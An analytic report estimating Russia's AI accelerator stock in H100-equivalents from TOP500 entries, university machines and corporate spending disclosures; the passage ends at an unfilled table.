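# Estimating Russia's AI compute: how many chips it has and how large a model it can train

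## What is being estimated, and in what units

Russia's AI compute is the combined capacity of the specialised chips in the country that can train and run AI models. It limits how large a model Russian developers can train at home, since the largest models need thousands of these chips working together for weeks or months. The Russian state does not publish a count of the chips. Outsiders infer the number from supercomputer rankings, company statements, trade records and government plans, which do not all measure the same thing.

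Most of the publicly known chips belong to companies. In the November 2021 edition of the TOP500, a twice-yearly ranking of the world's fastest supercomputers, three companies owned six of the seven Russian machines, according to ICT.Moscow's *Russia Climbs to No.8 in Global Ranking of Supercomputers for Aggregate Performance* (2021). The seventh was Lomonosov-2, a scientific supercomputer owned by Moscow State University. The companies were Sber, Yandex and MTS. Sber, the state-controlled bank also called Sberbank, runs its AI machines with its cloud company SberCloud, now called Cloud.ru. Yandex operates the country's main search engine and builds its supercomputers specifically for machine learning. MTS is a mobile operator that also sells cloud computing.

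After Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine in February 2022, the United States, the European Union and their partners banned exports of advanced chips to Russia, so Russian buyers could no longer purchase them openly. Owners also mostly stopped disclosing their machines, because announcing a new one reveals that somebody supplied it.

Public data on AI systems is incomplete in other countries too. *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (Pilz, Sanders and colleagues, 2025) covers about 500 large systems worldwide, which it estimates to be only 10–20% of global capacity. Companies owned about 80% of the capacity in the dataset by 2025, up from 40% in 2019, and they often keep the size of their largest systems vague so that competitors don't learn it. The paper also notes that governments increasingly lack data on their own national infrastructure. Epoch AI's *GPU Clusters Documentation* (2025) estimates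 that the maintained version of the dataset covers roughly 20–37% of all Nvidia H100 chips but about 2% of the chips that Nvidia designed for sale in China under export controls. If Russia resembles China in this respect, a list of publicly known machines will miss most of its AI chips.

### Accelerators, clusters and FLOP

An AI accelerator is a chip built for the parallel arithmetic that AI uses. Most accelerators are graphics processing units (GPUs), and the American company Nvidia makes the best-known ones. Not every GPU is an accelerator. When a chip isn't on their reference list, Pilz and colleagues look for circuits dedicated to multiplying matrices, support for low-precision numbers, fast memory, and a record of use in training a notable model. An ordinary office graphics card doesn't meet these criteria, so a trade figure for "graphics processors" can be far larger than the number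 of accelerators it includes.

A cluster is a group of accelerators connected by a network fast enough for them to work on one model together. Epoch AI's looser definition of a "GPU cluster" requires only that the accelerators be on one campus, and some of its clusters lack the fast network.

The unit of work is the floating-point operation, or FLOP, which is one addition or multiplication of non-integer numbers. Speed is the number of these operations per second, written FLOP/s. A petaflop/s is 10^15 of them per second and an exaflop/s is 10^18. Manufacturers advertise a theoretical peak, which assumes every arithmetic circuit on the chip is busy all the time. TOP500's *Frequently Asked Questions* compares this peak to a speed of light for the machine, which programs can approach but never exceed.

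### Why one machine has two very different speeds

A speed in FLOP/s means little without the number format, which sets how many bits the computer uses to store each number. A 64-bit number carries about 16 significant decimal digits, and the common 16-bit formats carry two or three. Most scientific simulation needs 64 bits, but machine learning works well enough with 32 and now often fewer, as *HPL-MxP Benchmark* (2025) explains. Short numbers take less circuitry to multiply and less time to move, so chip designers have mostly worked on making short formats faster. Nvidia says its A100 chip, from 2020, peaks at 19.5 trillion FLOP/s in 64-bit arithmetic and 312 trillion in 16-bit, which is 16 times as fast. Nvidia's more recent Blackwell generation is slower at 64-bit arithmetic than the generation before it.

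The TOP500 measures only 64-bit speed. Its test, Linpack, has the machine solve a dense system of n linear equations, which takes about (2/3)n³ operations by the prescribed method. The score is that count divided by the running time. A machine that solves a system of a million equations in 31 seconds has done about 6.7 × 10^17 operations and scores about 21.5 petaflop/s. The rules in TOP500's *The Linpack Benchmark* exclude any method that computes in lower precision and then refines the answer, so the 16-bit circuits that make an accelerator valuable for AI add nothing to the score.

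Yandex's largest ranked machine, Chervonenkis, has 1,592 A100s and a Linpack score of 21.53 petaflop/s, according to Yandex's *Supercomputers*. The same chips have a theoretical 16-bit peak of 1,592 × 312 teraflop/s, or about 497 petaflop/s, which is 23 times as much. The number format accounts for a factor of 16. The remaining factor of 1.4 arises because Linpack measures actual performance, which is lower than the theoretical peak. No training run would reach that peak either.

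Linpack scores can't be converted into AI capacity by multiplying them all by a fixed number such as 20, because the ratio varies too much between machines. A variant of the test, HPL-MxP, lets machines do most of the work in low precision and then restore 64-bit accuracy by repeated correction. In TOP500's *Highlights* (2026), the ten leading machines on this variant ran between 3.6 and 24.4 times as fast as on ordinary Linpack. The lowest ratio was for China's LineShine, which uses no accelerators and ranked first in the world on Linpack but fourth on HPL-MxP. The highest was for a SoftBank machine in Japan with Nvidia B200 chips, which ranked only 21st on Linpack. The TOP500 would therefore overstate the AI capacity of a country with many older scientific machines and understate that of a country with a few new accelerator clusters.

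It is safer to start from the number of chips. Pilz and colleagues calculated this number by dividing the accelerator cores listed in a TOP500 entry by the known number of cores per chip. Multiplying the chip count by the chip model's peak 16-bit performance gives a figure that is comparable across machines.

This works only for machines on the list, and entry is voluntary. Running Linpack takes an expensive system away from paying work, so cloud companies have little reason to enter. The November 2026 edition had the fewest new systems in the list's 33 years. *China retains fastest supercomputer in the world crown as AI data centers* (Shilov, 2026) links this to new hardware going into AI data centres.

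### The H100-equivalent

Russia's known accelerators come from several generations, so a bare chip count misleads. The usual remedy is to express them all in terms of one chip, Nvidia's H100 of 2022. The H100-equivalent of a stock is its total 16-bit performance divided by that of a single H100:

H100-equivalents = (number of chips × 16-bit FLOP/s per chip, added up over all models) ÷ 989 trillion

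The table gives the conversion for the three Nvidia chips that matter most in the rest of this report. All figures are for the version of each chip made for dense servers. They come from Nvidia's (2019) specifications for the V100 and its current pages for the A100 and H100.

| Chip | 16-bit peak, trillion FLOP/s | H100-equivalents per chip | Chips per H100-equivalent | Memory bandwidth, TB/s | Chip-to-chip link, GB/s |
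|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| V100 | 125 | 0.126 | 7.9 | 0.90 | 300 |
| A100 (80 GB) | 312 | 0.315 | 3.2 | 2.04 | 600 |
| H100 | 989 | 1 | 1 | 3.35 | 900 |

For 1,000 A100s the arithmetic is 1,000 × 312 ÷ 989 ≈ 315 H100-equivalents.

Misreading a data sheet can easily put an estimate off by a factor of two. Nvidia's H100 page lists 1,979 trillion FLOP/s at 16 bits, with an asterisk because the figure assumes sparsity, a technique in which the chip skips multiplications by zero when the model's numbers contain zeros in a suitable pattern. Large training runs seldom use sparsity, and the figure without it is half as large. Dividing the A100's 312 trillion FLOP/s, which excludes sparsity, by the H100's 1,979 trillion makes an A100 equivalent to 0.16 of an H100, when the like-for-like ratio is 0.315. The version of the chip matters less. A V100 on a plug-in card peaks at 112 trillion FLOP/s, compared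 with 125 trillion for the server module, and the H100 NVL, also a card, reaches about 84% of the standard H100's peak.

Government and company announcements often give a capacity in exaflop/s without stating the number format. By the H100's specifications, one exaflop/s could mean about 14,900 chips if the figure is 64-bit, 1,010 if it is 16-bit, 505 if it is 16-bit with sparsity, and 253 if it is 8-bit with sparsity. The highest count is almost 60 times the lowest. Later calculations can't correct an error that large, so an announced capacity without a format is nearly useless as evidence.

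Epoch AI estimates that the world's deployed AI compute exceeds 15 million H100-equivalents, as reported by the Chinese journalist 翁 (2026) in *全CPU架构，中国超算“灵晟”蝉联世界第一*. Chervonenkis has about 500 H100-equivalents, roughly 1/30,000 of that.

### What the conversion ignores

The H100-equivalent measures only arithmetic performance, and its most obvious omission is memory. A V100 has about an eighth of an H100's 16-bit performance but more than a quarter of its memory bandwidth, the speed at which a chip can fetch its data. Bandwidth is often the bottleneck when a model answers users' questions, so the standard conversion probably undervalues old chips for that purpose. It may overvalue them for training because the V100 has no hardware support for bfloat16, the 16-bit format that most developers of large models now prefer.

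Converting to H100-equivalents also leaves out networking. A thousand A100s convert to 315 H100-equivalents whether they are in one hall or spread across fifty cities. Nvidia sells the A100 as a plug-in card and as a server module, both with a peak of 312 trillion FLOP/s. Within a server, the module exchanges data with its neighbours at 600 GB/s. The card reaches that speed only with one other card, through a special bridge, and is otherwise limited to 64 GB/s. The modules are therefore much better for training large models, but a shipping record that lists "A100" may not show which version was shipped.

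Software matters most for chips from makers other than Nvidia. *Ascend to Science* (2026) describes an effort to run HPL-MxP on three generations of Huawei's Ascend accelerators, the main Chinese alternative to Nvidia. The engineers had to move some steps onto ordinary processors, because the accelerator's low-precision arithmetic would have been fragile or inefficient for them, and then coordinate calculation, placement and communication across the whole system. Their task was scientific computing, which is harder on such chips than AI training. Still, a buyer who switches from Nvidia to Ascend must do similar engineering before getting useful work out of the advertised peak performance, and the conversion to H100-equivalents does not account for this.

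### Four quantities that are easy to confuse

"How much AI compute does Russia have?" can mean at least four things.

- **Installed stock** is every AI accelerator physically in the country, whether or not it works or is free.
- **Usable stock** is the part that works, has power and can be assigned to training. Chips that are already busy with search results or speech recognition for customers fall outside it.
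- **The largest single cluster** is the biggest group of accelerators that can work on one model over a fast network.
- **Training compute** is the total FLOP spent on training one model. It is an amount of work, so it depends on how long the run lasted and on utilisation, the share of peak performance that the run achieved, as well as on the number of chips.

An invented example shows how far these quantities can diverge. In Country A, dozens of banks, telecoms firms and ministries have bought accelerators for years. The country has 40,000 H100-equivalents, of which 4,000 are broken or without power and 28,000 run services for customers. Its largest cluster holds 1,000, and the owner can spare it for a 30-day training run. Country B has 6,000 H100-equivalents, but one laboratory has 5,000 of them in a single cluster and trains a model on it for 90 days. Both runs achieve 40% utilisation.

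| | Country A | Country B |
|---|---|---|
| Installed stock, H100-equivalents | 40,000 | 6,000 |
| Usable stock, H100-equivalents | 8,000 | 5,500 |
| Largest single cluster, H100-equivalents | 1,000 | 5,000 |
| Training compute of the largest model, FLOP | 1.0 × 10^24 | 1.5 × 10^25 |

Country A has nearly seven times the installed stock of Country B, but Country B has trained a model with 15 times the compute of Country A's. A ranking by installed stock would be a good guide to which country can serve more users, but of little use for telling which has the larger model.

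Developers can train a model with more compute than the largest cluster provides. They can split a run across several sites, and Pilz and colleagues expect power shortages to push the biggest companies to do this, though slow links between sites make it harder. Developers can also rent chips abroad, so some or all of the compute used to train a Russian model may never have been in Russia.

Each kind of evidence helps estimate a different row of the table. Import records, where they are reliable, give some indication of installed stock. A TOP500 entry describes one machine, and a developer's technical paper may allow an estimate of training compute. Nobody publishes the usable stock, so any figure for it depends on assumptions about breakdowns, electricity and competing work.

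## The machines Russia listed on the TOP500 before 2022

The best-documented AI chips in Russia are in seven machines that their owners had entered on the TOP500 by November 2021. Outsiders can work out how many accelerators most of these machines held from the list entries and the owners' publicity. They have learned very little about Russian AI compute from the list since then.

### How a machine gets onto the list

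To enter a machine in the TOP500, its owner runs the Linpack benchmark and submits the result to the list's editors on a form. The Next Platform's *Modest HPC Centers Drive Top500 Supercomputer Rankings This Time Around* (2025) describes the ranking as a list of the machines that "happened to submit" results.

A good Linpack score takes expert work, and chip makers used to supply some of it. Skoltech, a research university in Moscow, entered its machine Zhores in a similar ranking for Russia and its neighbours. In *'Zhores'* (2019), the Skoltech team thanks staff of Intel and Nvidia for helping to run Linpack, and a colleague at Moscow State University for helping with the forms. Nvidia ended its official dealings with Russia after the 2022 invasion, so a Russian owner with a new machine would now have to do without that help.

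Owners also decide how much of their hardware to test. TOP500 (2026) lists four Microsoft clusters in different Azure regions, all with the same core count and score. These are evidently standard-sized pieces of a much larger fleet, and their scores don't indicate its size.

### From Lomonosov-2 to Chervonenkis

Russia had 12 machines on the TOP500 in 2012, five in 2017 and two in 2020, according to OpenNET's *Опубликована 68 редакция рейтинга самых высокопроизводительных суперкомпьютеров* (2026). Universities and research institutes were once the important owners. Lomonosov-2 had been the country's top-ranked machine for nearly five years when HPCwire (2019) profiled it.

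The bank Sber overtook Lomonosov-2 in November 2019 with Christofari, which was more than twice as fast on Linpack. Christofari consists of Nvidia DGX-2 servers with 16 V100s each. Sber used it for work such as speech recognition in its call centres and rented time on it to outside customers through SberCloud.

MTS launched Grom in July 2021, and Sber unveiled Christofari Neo in November. Within days, the new TOP500 listed three Yandex machines faster than Neo, and Data Center Dynamics had to update a story that had called Neo the most powerful supercomputer in Russia. Yandex had assembled more than 3,700 A100s, none of which had appeared on an earlier edition of the list. This was before the export bans, when Russian companies had good reason to show off their chips. If a stock of that size could stay off the list then, a machine's absence from it now is very weak evidence that the machine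 doesn't exist.

### Counting the chips

The table lists the seven entries, with ranks from ICT.Moscow. The last column uses the conversion from the previous section, in which an A100 equals 0.315 H100s and a V100 equals 0.126.

| Machine | Owner | Rank, Nov 2021 | Linpack, petaflop/s | Accelerators | Number | H100-equivalents |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chervonenkis | Yandex | 19 | 21.53 | A100 80 GB | 1,592 | 502 |
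| Galushkin | Yandex | 36 | 16.02 | A100 80 GB | 1,088 | 343 |
| Lyapunov | Yandex | 40 | 12.81 | A100 40 GB | 1,096 | 346 |
| Christofari Neo | Sber | 43 | 11.95 | A100 80 GB | 792 (derived) | 250 |
| Christofari | Sber | 72 | about 6.7 | V100 | 1,100–1,200 (estimated) | 139–152 |
| Lomonosov-2 | Moscow State University | 241 | 2.48 | K40m, P100 | unknown | at most 20 |
| Grom | MTS | 294 | 2.2 | probably A100 | 145–180 (estimated) | 46–57 |

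Yandex published the number of chips in each of its machines, and ICT.Moscow's *Galushkin* (2021) and *Lyapunov* (2021) repeat the figures for the two smaller ones. Sber disclosed only that Neo had "more than 700" A100s, but the exact number can be calculated from the core count in its TOP500 entry. The list counts each A100 as 108 cores, so a server with eight A100s and two 64-core processors has 8 × 108 + 2 × 64 = 992 cores. Dividing the Galushkin machine's 134,912 cores by 992 gives exactly 136 servers, which matches Yandex's figure, so the method works. The same calculation for Neo's 98,208 cores gives 99 servers, or 792 A100s.

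For Chervonenkis and Lyapunov, the same division gives 195 and 132 servers, but Yandex reports 199 and 137. The company seems to have left a few servers out of the test. The table uses Yandex's counts, which are 2–4% higher.

Christofari's chip count has to be estimated by comparison with Nvidia's own V100 machine on the list, which has 127,488 cores and a score of 9.44 petaflop/s. That core count corresponds to 96 servers of 16 chips, or 1,536 V100s, each contributing about 6.1 teraflop/s. At that rate, Christofari's score would require nearly 1,100 V100s. Nvidia's machine uses the DGX-2H, a faster version of Christofari's servers, so Sber probably needed somewhat more chips, perhaps 1,200.

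Grom's chip count is the least certain. If it uses A100s, as most new Nvidia machines did in 2021, it should get between 12 and 15 teraflop/s from each chip, like the other Russian A100 machines. Its 2.2 petaflop/s would then take between 145 and 180 chips.

Lomonosov-2 has older Nvidia chips, the K40m and the P100, and its TOP500 entry lists a theoretical 64-bit peak of 4.95 petaflop/s. The P100 is four times as fast at 16 bits as at 64, and the K40m gains less. Even if the whole peak came from P100s, the machine would reach about 20 petaflop/s at 16 bits, or 20 H100-equivalents. Grom ranks below it on Linpack but probably has more than twice its capacity for AI.

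The national total then takes only a few steps:

- Yandex's three machines have 1,592 + 1,088 + 1,096 = 3,776 A100s. Their combined 16-bit peak is 3,776 × 312 teraflop/s ≈ 1.18 exaflop/s, and dividing by the H100's 989 teraflop/s gives about 1,190 H100-equivalents.
- Christofari Neo has a peak of 792 × 312 teraflop/s ≈ 247 petaflop/s, which adds 250.
- Christofari, at 125 teraflop/s per V100, has a peak of 138–150 petaflop/s and adds about 145. This brings the total for Yandex and Sber to just under 1,600.
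- Grom and Lomonosov-2 together add between 46 and 77.

All seven machines come to about 1,650 H100-equivalents, give or take 20. Yandex owned more than 70% of this capacity.

Linpack scores alone would have given a less accurate picture, even among machines with the same type of chip. Lyapunov has 38% more A100s than Christofari Neo but scored only 7% higher. Lyapunov's chips have half as much memory, which limits it to smaller Linpack problems, and these run less efficiently. Tuning may also matter, since a Korea Telecom machine with the same Nvidia server model and core count as Neo scored 13% lower.

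Yandex's Chervonenkis, at around 500 H100-equivalents, was the largest machine on the list and the largest cluster documented in Russia by 2021. Each of the Yandex and Sber machines counts as a cluster because it has a fast network called InfiniBand. ICT.Moscow's *Chervonenkis* (2021) reports that the machine's design let Yandex build a larger cluster and train its largest models about twice as fast as on a standard one. SberCloud gave customers access to Christofari and Neo through one service, but a single training run couldn't necessarily use both at full speed.

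### Five years without a new entry

The Russian machines have fallen in rank, while their scores and core counts have stayed the same. The ranks below come from TOP500 for June 2024 and OpenNET for 2026.

| Machine | Nov 2021 | June 2024 | June 2026 | Nov 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chervonenkis | 19 | 42 | 101 | 107 |
| Galushkin | 36 | 69 | 134 | 140 |
| Lyapunov | 40 | 79 | 161 | 172 |
| Christofari Neo | 43 | 83 | 167 | 181 |
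| Christofari | 72 | below 100 | 257 | 273 |

Lomonosov-2 and Grom are no longer on the list. The machine in last place now scores 2.857 petaflop/s (ServerNews, *Самый скучный TOP500 за всю историю, но с небольшим китайским сюрпризом*, 2026), more than either of them achieved. OpenNET counts seven Russian machines from 2021 to 2024, six from November 2024 to June 2025, and five in 2026. All five were already listed in November 2021, so it appears that no Russian owner has added a new machine to the list since.

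Among Russia's neighbours, Kazakhstan has two machines on the November 2026 list, in 110th and 128th place, and Uzbekistan has one in 343rd. The Kazakh machines use Nvidia's H200, which has the same 16-bit peak as the H100 but more memory. Their core counts correspond to 464 and 400 chips, or 864 H100-equivalents in total. Kazakhstan's listed AI compute is more than half of Russia's. The list probably understates Russia's compute, because Kazakh owners can buy such chips legally and announce them, while Russian owners have good reason to keep quiet.

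An entry's country can also mislead readers looking for Russian companies. ISEG, which ranked 19th in June 2024, is listed under the Netherlands and isn't part of Russia's stock, but it belongs to Nebius, the cloud company that Yandex's Dutch parent kept when it sold the Russian business that year. ISEG's core count corresponds to 1,520 H100s, nearly as much capacity as all seven Russian entries of 2021 combined.

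### What the entries prove

The entries establish a firm minimum for November 2021 of about 4,570 A100s in four machines, plus more than a thousand V100s in Christofari. The scores imply most of the A100 total without relying on the owners' chip counts. The four A100 machines scored a combined 62.3 petaflop/s, and an A100 has a 64-bit peak of 19.5 teraflop/s, so they would need about 3,200 A100s even if every chip ran at its theoretical limit, which none does. All four entries also list Nvidia as a vendor, so the chips' maker was publicly associated with the machines.

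The real 2021 stock is much harder to estimate than this minimum. Yandex and Sber both run clouds, and cloud companies seldom enter most of their hardware on the TOP500. According to an Epoch AI estimate cited in Открытые системы's *Китай по-прежнему лидирует в рейтинге Top500* (2026), five American cloud companies owned 71% of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025. Few of their data centres are on the list. Chips that Yandex used to answer search queries in 2021, or that SberCloud rented out one server at a time, could easily be missing from the Russian entries too.

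The minimum also can't be assumed to hold in 2026, because owners can keep their place on the list without rerunning Linpack. An unchanged score is therefore not evidence of a machine's current condition. The November 2026 edition appeared weeks after drone strikes on Yandex and Sber data centres, and it still lists all five machines with their 2021 scores. If the entry threshold kept rising at its 2026 rate of about 7% every six months, Christofari's score would keep it on the list until about 2032.

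A machine's hardware may have changed even if its TOP500 entry has not. Market participants told T-invariant, an independent outlet that covers Russian science, that all six of the machines owned by Yandex, Sber and MTS had been upgraded with parts obtained through grey or black imports (*“Sunny Peak” of Sparrow Hills*, 2024). If that is right, some of the listed machines may now be larger than their entries suggest. The sources gave no quantities, so the upgrades can't be included in a total.

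### The domestic ranking

Russia also had its own list, the Top50, which Moscow State University compiled for Russia and other former Soviet countries. It included university machines too slow for the TOP500. Its compilers suspended it after the invasion. In a notice that T-invariant quotes, they said the lists could no longer reflect developments objectively and might lead people to misinterpret the statistics.

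The rest of the Top50 probably adds no more than a few hundred H100-equivalents to the total for the seven TOP500 machines. HSE University's cHARISMa supercomputer in Moscow ranked sixth in September 2019, according to the university. Kostenetskiy (2026) lists its later accelerators as 48 A100s, 116 V100s and four H100s on plug-in cards. Together these equal about 33 H100s, or 2% of the total for the seven TOP500 machines. Many lower-ranked machines were scientific clusters with few or no accelerators.

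cHARISMa is more interesting for the dates of its chips. Nvidia began selling the H100 after the export bans of 2022, and the university has since added H200s, which are newer still. So at least one Russian university has obtained restricted chips in small numbers and says so on its website. By then the domestic ranking had stopped, and the machine was much too small for the TOP500.

### MSU-270: 400 petaflop/s of what?

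The best-known Russian machine that never appeared on the TOP500 is MSU-270, which Moscow State University opened on 1 September 2023. The university's rector, Viktor Sadovnichy, said it might be the second or third most powerful in the world. The university announced its performance as "400 AI petaflops" without giving the number format, chip model or chip count. In *Russian 400 AI PetaFLOPS Supercomputer for AI Comes Online*, Tom's Hardware reported that the machine had around 100 of the "latest graphics accelerators" and guessed that the performance figure was for 16-bit arithmetic.

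That guess doesn't fit the chip count. Dividing 400 petaflop/s by 100 gives 4 petaflop/s per accelerator. The H100, the fastest chip Nvidia was selling at the time, reaches 0.99 petaflop/s at 16 bits, or 1.98 with sparsity. It reaches 3.96 only at 8 bits with sparsity, which gives 396 petaflop/s for 100 H100s. Both figures are true if the machine has about 100 H100s and the university used the highest number on the data sheet. Such a machine would have a peak of 99 petaflop/s at 16 bits without sparsity.

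If the figure of 100 accelerators is wrong, other combinations can also give 400 petaflop/s:

| If "400 AI petaflops" means | H100s needed | A100s needed | H100-equivalents |
|---|---|---|---|
| 16-bit | 404 | 1,282 | 404 |
| 16-bit with sparsity | 202 | 641 | 202 |
| 8-bit with sparsity | 101 | 321 | 101 |

There are reasons to suspect that the university's machine uses Nvidia A100s. T-invariant found that the components in the university's contracts, which carried the unknown brand name Solar Peak, matched Nvidia products, except for the switches, which matched Huawei ones. A former employee described the servers as Supermicro copies of Nvidia's DGX with AMD processors. Nvidia used AMD processors in the DGX A100 but switched to Intel for the DGX H100. The university gives the speed of the computing network as 200 Gbit/s, which is typical of A100 clusters, whereas H100 clusters usually have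 400 Gbit/s. The government also allocated the money in December 2021 and March 2022, before anyone could buy an H100.

The cost also suggests A100s. The two contracts came to about 2.8 billion roubles, which T-invariant converts to $25–28 million. For 100 chips, that would be at least $250,000 each, far above the market price of an H100 even with a generous allowance for networking, storage and middlemen. For 640 A100s, it would be around $40,000 each, which is much more plausible. Nvidia advertised the eight-chip DGX A100 as having 5 petaflops of AI performance, a 16-bit figure with sparsity, so 80 of these servers would total exactly 400 petaflops. The "around 100 accelerators" might then be a garbled count of servers. This evidence isn't conclusive, but about 640 A100s, or 200 H100-equivalents, fits the known details better than 100 H100s does.

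The machine seems to exist and be in use. In February 2026, a visitor from the Joint Institute for Nuclear Research (JINR), an international physics centre near Moscow, saw the computing centre that houses it, according to JINR's *Strengthening collaboration in supercomputing with Russia’s leading university*. In T-invariant's *“Sovereign” AI on Chinese Chips*, researchers at the university said that it runs only AI work and that few people outside a small circle have access. Scientists from any Russian institution could apply for time on the older Lomonosov machines.

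The rector's claim about MSU-270's world rank probably came from comparing its 400 petaflop/s with a different kind of number. Japan's Fugaku, second on the TOP500 that summer, scored 442 petaflop/s, but that was a measured 64-bit speed. MSU-270 wouldn't have been first even in Russia, because on the most generous reading of its figure it has 404 H100-equivalents, about a fifth fewer than Chervonenkis.

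## Chips that companies say they bought after 2022

Russian owners have stopped adding machines to the TOP500, so most evidence of later purchases comes from what companies, or people close to them, have told investors, customers and journalists. A purchase counts as disclosed here if a public statement names the organisation that acquired the AI accelerators. Each statement below omits at least one of the number of chips, the model and the date.

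The table lists the main kinds of statement, starting with the most trustworthy.

| Kind of statement | What it usually gives | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Audited accounts | Total spending | Chips are mixed with other equipment |
| Product pages of GPU clouds | Chip models for rent | No quantities |
| Executives' remarks | AI budgets and plans | Nobody outside can check them, and "AI" can cover almost anything |
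| Anonymous insiders | Occasionally a number of chips | Readers can't judge the person's access or motives |

Unfortunately, the trustworthy kinds are the least informative about quantity. The best-known chip count comes from an anonymous insider.

### Sber's 9,000 GPUs

*As DeepSeek Rises, Russia Falls Behind On AI* (Dobrynin, 2025), a February 2025 article for the US-funded broadcaster Radio Free Europe/Radio Liberty (RFE/RL), cited an AI expert with close ties to Sber's AI team. The expert said the bank had accumulated around 9,000 GPUs since February 2022. RFE/RL could not confirm the number, and the article doesn't give the chip models.

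The capacity of these chips depends heavily on which model they are. The 9,000 chips would equal about 2,840 H100s if they were all A100s (9,000 × 312 ÷ 989), or 9,000 if they were all H100s. Even the lower figure is about seven times the capacity of Sber's two machines on the TOP500, and 1.7 times the combined capacity of all seven Russian entries of 2021.

The lower figure isn't a firm minimum, though. "GPUs" could include workstation and gaming cards, which some Russian clouds also rent out for AI. "Sber" may or may not include its cloud company, Cloud.ru. If the expert meant everything Sber owned by 2025, the two Christofari machines would already account for about 1,900 of the 9,000.

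According to T-invariant's *“Sovereign” Means Military*, small wholesale firms that come and go on Russia's grey market can supply even H100s, but the trade deals mainly in older models and leaves Russian buyers two to three years behind. With that delay, Sber would have bought mostly A100s in 2022 and 2023, and larger numbers of H100s only from 2024. A guess of two-thirds A100s and one-third H100s, which is more realistic than either extreme, gives about 4,900 H100-equivalents. T-invariant expects serious trouble for a buyer who wants 200,000 H100s rather than 10,000 processors, so the quantity is plausible too.

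An invoice or customs record that named the servers would narrow the range most. A technical paper on how Sber trained its language model, GigaChat, could also help if it gave the number and type of chips. Electricity use would be a weaker clue. Nvidia rates the server version of the A100 at 400 watts and the H100's at 700, so 9,000 chips would draw 3.6 megawatts at full load if they were A100s and 6.3 if they were H100s, not counting the rest of the servers and the cooling.

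Sber may also own chips that it bought before the invasion and never listed on the TOP500. Tom's Hardware's *Russia's Sberbank wants Chinese chips for its GigaChat AI* mentions "stockpiled Western GPUs" at the bank but gives no quantity or source. Mironenko's *How Russia is losing the AI race*, published by the independent Russian outlet The Bell, reports that nobody in the Russian market bought expensive GPUs ahead of time. Mironenko's account fits the timing better, because Russian companies began working seriously on large language models only after ChatGPT's success in late 2022, when the export bans were already in force. A large hidden prewar stockpile therefore seems unlikely, apart from ordinary cloud hardware that companies never listed.

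### Why companies seldom give numbers

Announcing a purchase can expose the supplier to sanctions, and Dobrynin reports that this risk already makes Chinese and Indian companies wary of such deals. T-invariant expects enforcers to notice large quantities and close the channel, which would also hurt the buyer. According to a February 2025 Reuters report carried by ThePrint, some projects are secret for other reasons, which makes the true state of Russian AI hard to assess.

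The same companies want to attract customers and convince the government that they are leaders in AI. They can try to do both by publishing figures that don't reveal the size of any purchase.

Selectel, a Russian cloud company, presented Nvidia's H200, H100, RTX 6000 Pro and 4090 among the GPUs that its customers can rent. This is good evidence that it has some of each, because a customer could rent one and check. But the list doesn't show how many it has, so it could have eight H200s or several hundred. Selectel also introduced cheaper GPU rentals that it can interrupt. Cloud companies generally use such offers to sell idle capacity, so Selectel's chips are probably not fully booked all the time.

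In June 2026 the cloud company Itglobal.com announced that it had expanded its GPU cluster fivefold, according to CNews' *Itglobal.com расширил GPU-инфраструктуру на фоне роста спроса на ИИ-инфраструктуру* (2026). That multiple alone isn't enough to work out the number of chips, since a fivefold expansion could take a cluster from 8 chips to 40 or from 200 to 1,000. Some of the chips may also be outside Russia, because Itglobal.com is the international cloud arm of its parent group, ITG.

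Performance figures are more informative when they include the number format. HSE University plans to launch a second cluster by the end of 2026 with more than 360 petaflop/s in a 4-bit format. The H100 has no hardware support for 4-bit arithmetic, so the university must be planning to use newer chips. On Nvidia's B200, the 4-bit peak is four times the 16-bit peak, or eight times if the 4-bit figure assumes sparsity. If the cluster uses B200s, 360 petaflop/s would be about 91 H100-equivalents without sparsity, or 45 with it. That figure is close to the "400 AI petaflops" of Moscow State University's MSU-270, but the new cluster would probably have less than half of MSU-270's capacity.

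An AI service can process many tokens, or short pieces of text, with few chips. Yandex Cloud reports that business customers processed 234 billion tokens through its AI service in 2025, about seven times as many as the year before, including more than 150 billion in the last quarter. A language model does roughly two FLOP per parameter for each token, so a model with 100 billion parameters would need 2 × 10^11 × 1.5 × 10^11 = 3 × 10^22 FLOP for that quarter's traffic. An H100 running at only 10% of its peak does about 7.9 × 10^20 FLOP in 92 days, so about 40 H100s would have been enough on average. Yandex would need more to handle busy hours, and the calculation leaves out its consumer products, but the service's rapid growth is little evidence of how many chips the company has.

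Smaller buyers add to the uncertainty. CNews' *Что происходит на российском рынке ИИ-инфраструктуры* (2026) describes interviews with major customers and manufacturers between July and September 2026. Most customers wanted balanced systems for running existing models, not the largest GPU clusters. Such purchases would add to Russia's installed stock in many small lots, few of which would be publicly announced or be very useful for training a large model.

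### From roubles to chips

Companies are more open about how much they spend on AI than about which chips they buy. In November 2025 Sber's chief executive, Herman Gref, told journalists that the bank had invested just over 100 billion roubles in AI in 2024 and 150 billion in 2025, and would invest 350 billion in 2026, according to Interfax's *Sberbank to increase investments in AI to 350 bln rubles in 2026* (2025). He said practically all of it would go on generative AI, and mentioned the cost of developing, training and experimenting with models. The spending presumably includes salaries as well as hardware.

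Sber may spend a growing share of its money on data centres. Gref said in November 2026 that the bank intended to build its own and might buy companies that already operate them (Kommersant, *Глава Сбербанка допустил покупку игроков на рынке дата-центров*, 2026). Buying an operator could give Sber more chips without increasing Russia's total.

Yandex spent 55 billion roubles on its assistant, Alice AI, in 2025, according to its *Яндекс объявляет финансовые результаты за IV квартал 2025 года и 2025 год* (2026). The results are unaudited, and the sum combines capital spending, which would include chips, with operating costs. The company also spent about 18 billion roubles on self-driving technology, which covered computing power, staff, delivery robots and vehicles.

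Turning such sums into chips takes three further numbers:

accelerators bought = AI spending × share spent on AI servers × accelerators' share of the server price ÷ price per accelerator

Nobody outside Sber knows what share it spent on AI servers. Gref's remarks are consistent with any share from a small fraction to well over half.

Dealers' price lists give an idea of the accelerators' share of a server's price. Servermall's *Servers with GPU*, a catalogue for buyers in Europe and the United States, lists a server with eight H100s at €383,733 before tax, or about $430,000. Mironenko puts advanced GPUs at $30,000–40,000 each, so eight would cost $240,000–320,000, or 56–74% of the server's price. Servermall also lists a cheaper eight-H100 server at €273,624, and chips at $30,000 each would make up 78% of its price.

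Mironenko adds that the chips cost more in Russia because of the logistics of parallel import, in which traders bring in goods without the maker's consent, usually through a third country. He doesn't say how much more, so the table applies the formula to Sber's 150 billion roubles for 2025 with an assumed extra cost of 10%, 30% or 50%. It uses the November 2026 exchange rates of 82.66 roubles to the dollar and 92.70 to the euro.

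| | Low | Middle | High |
|---|---|---|---|
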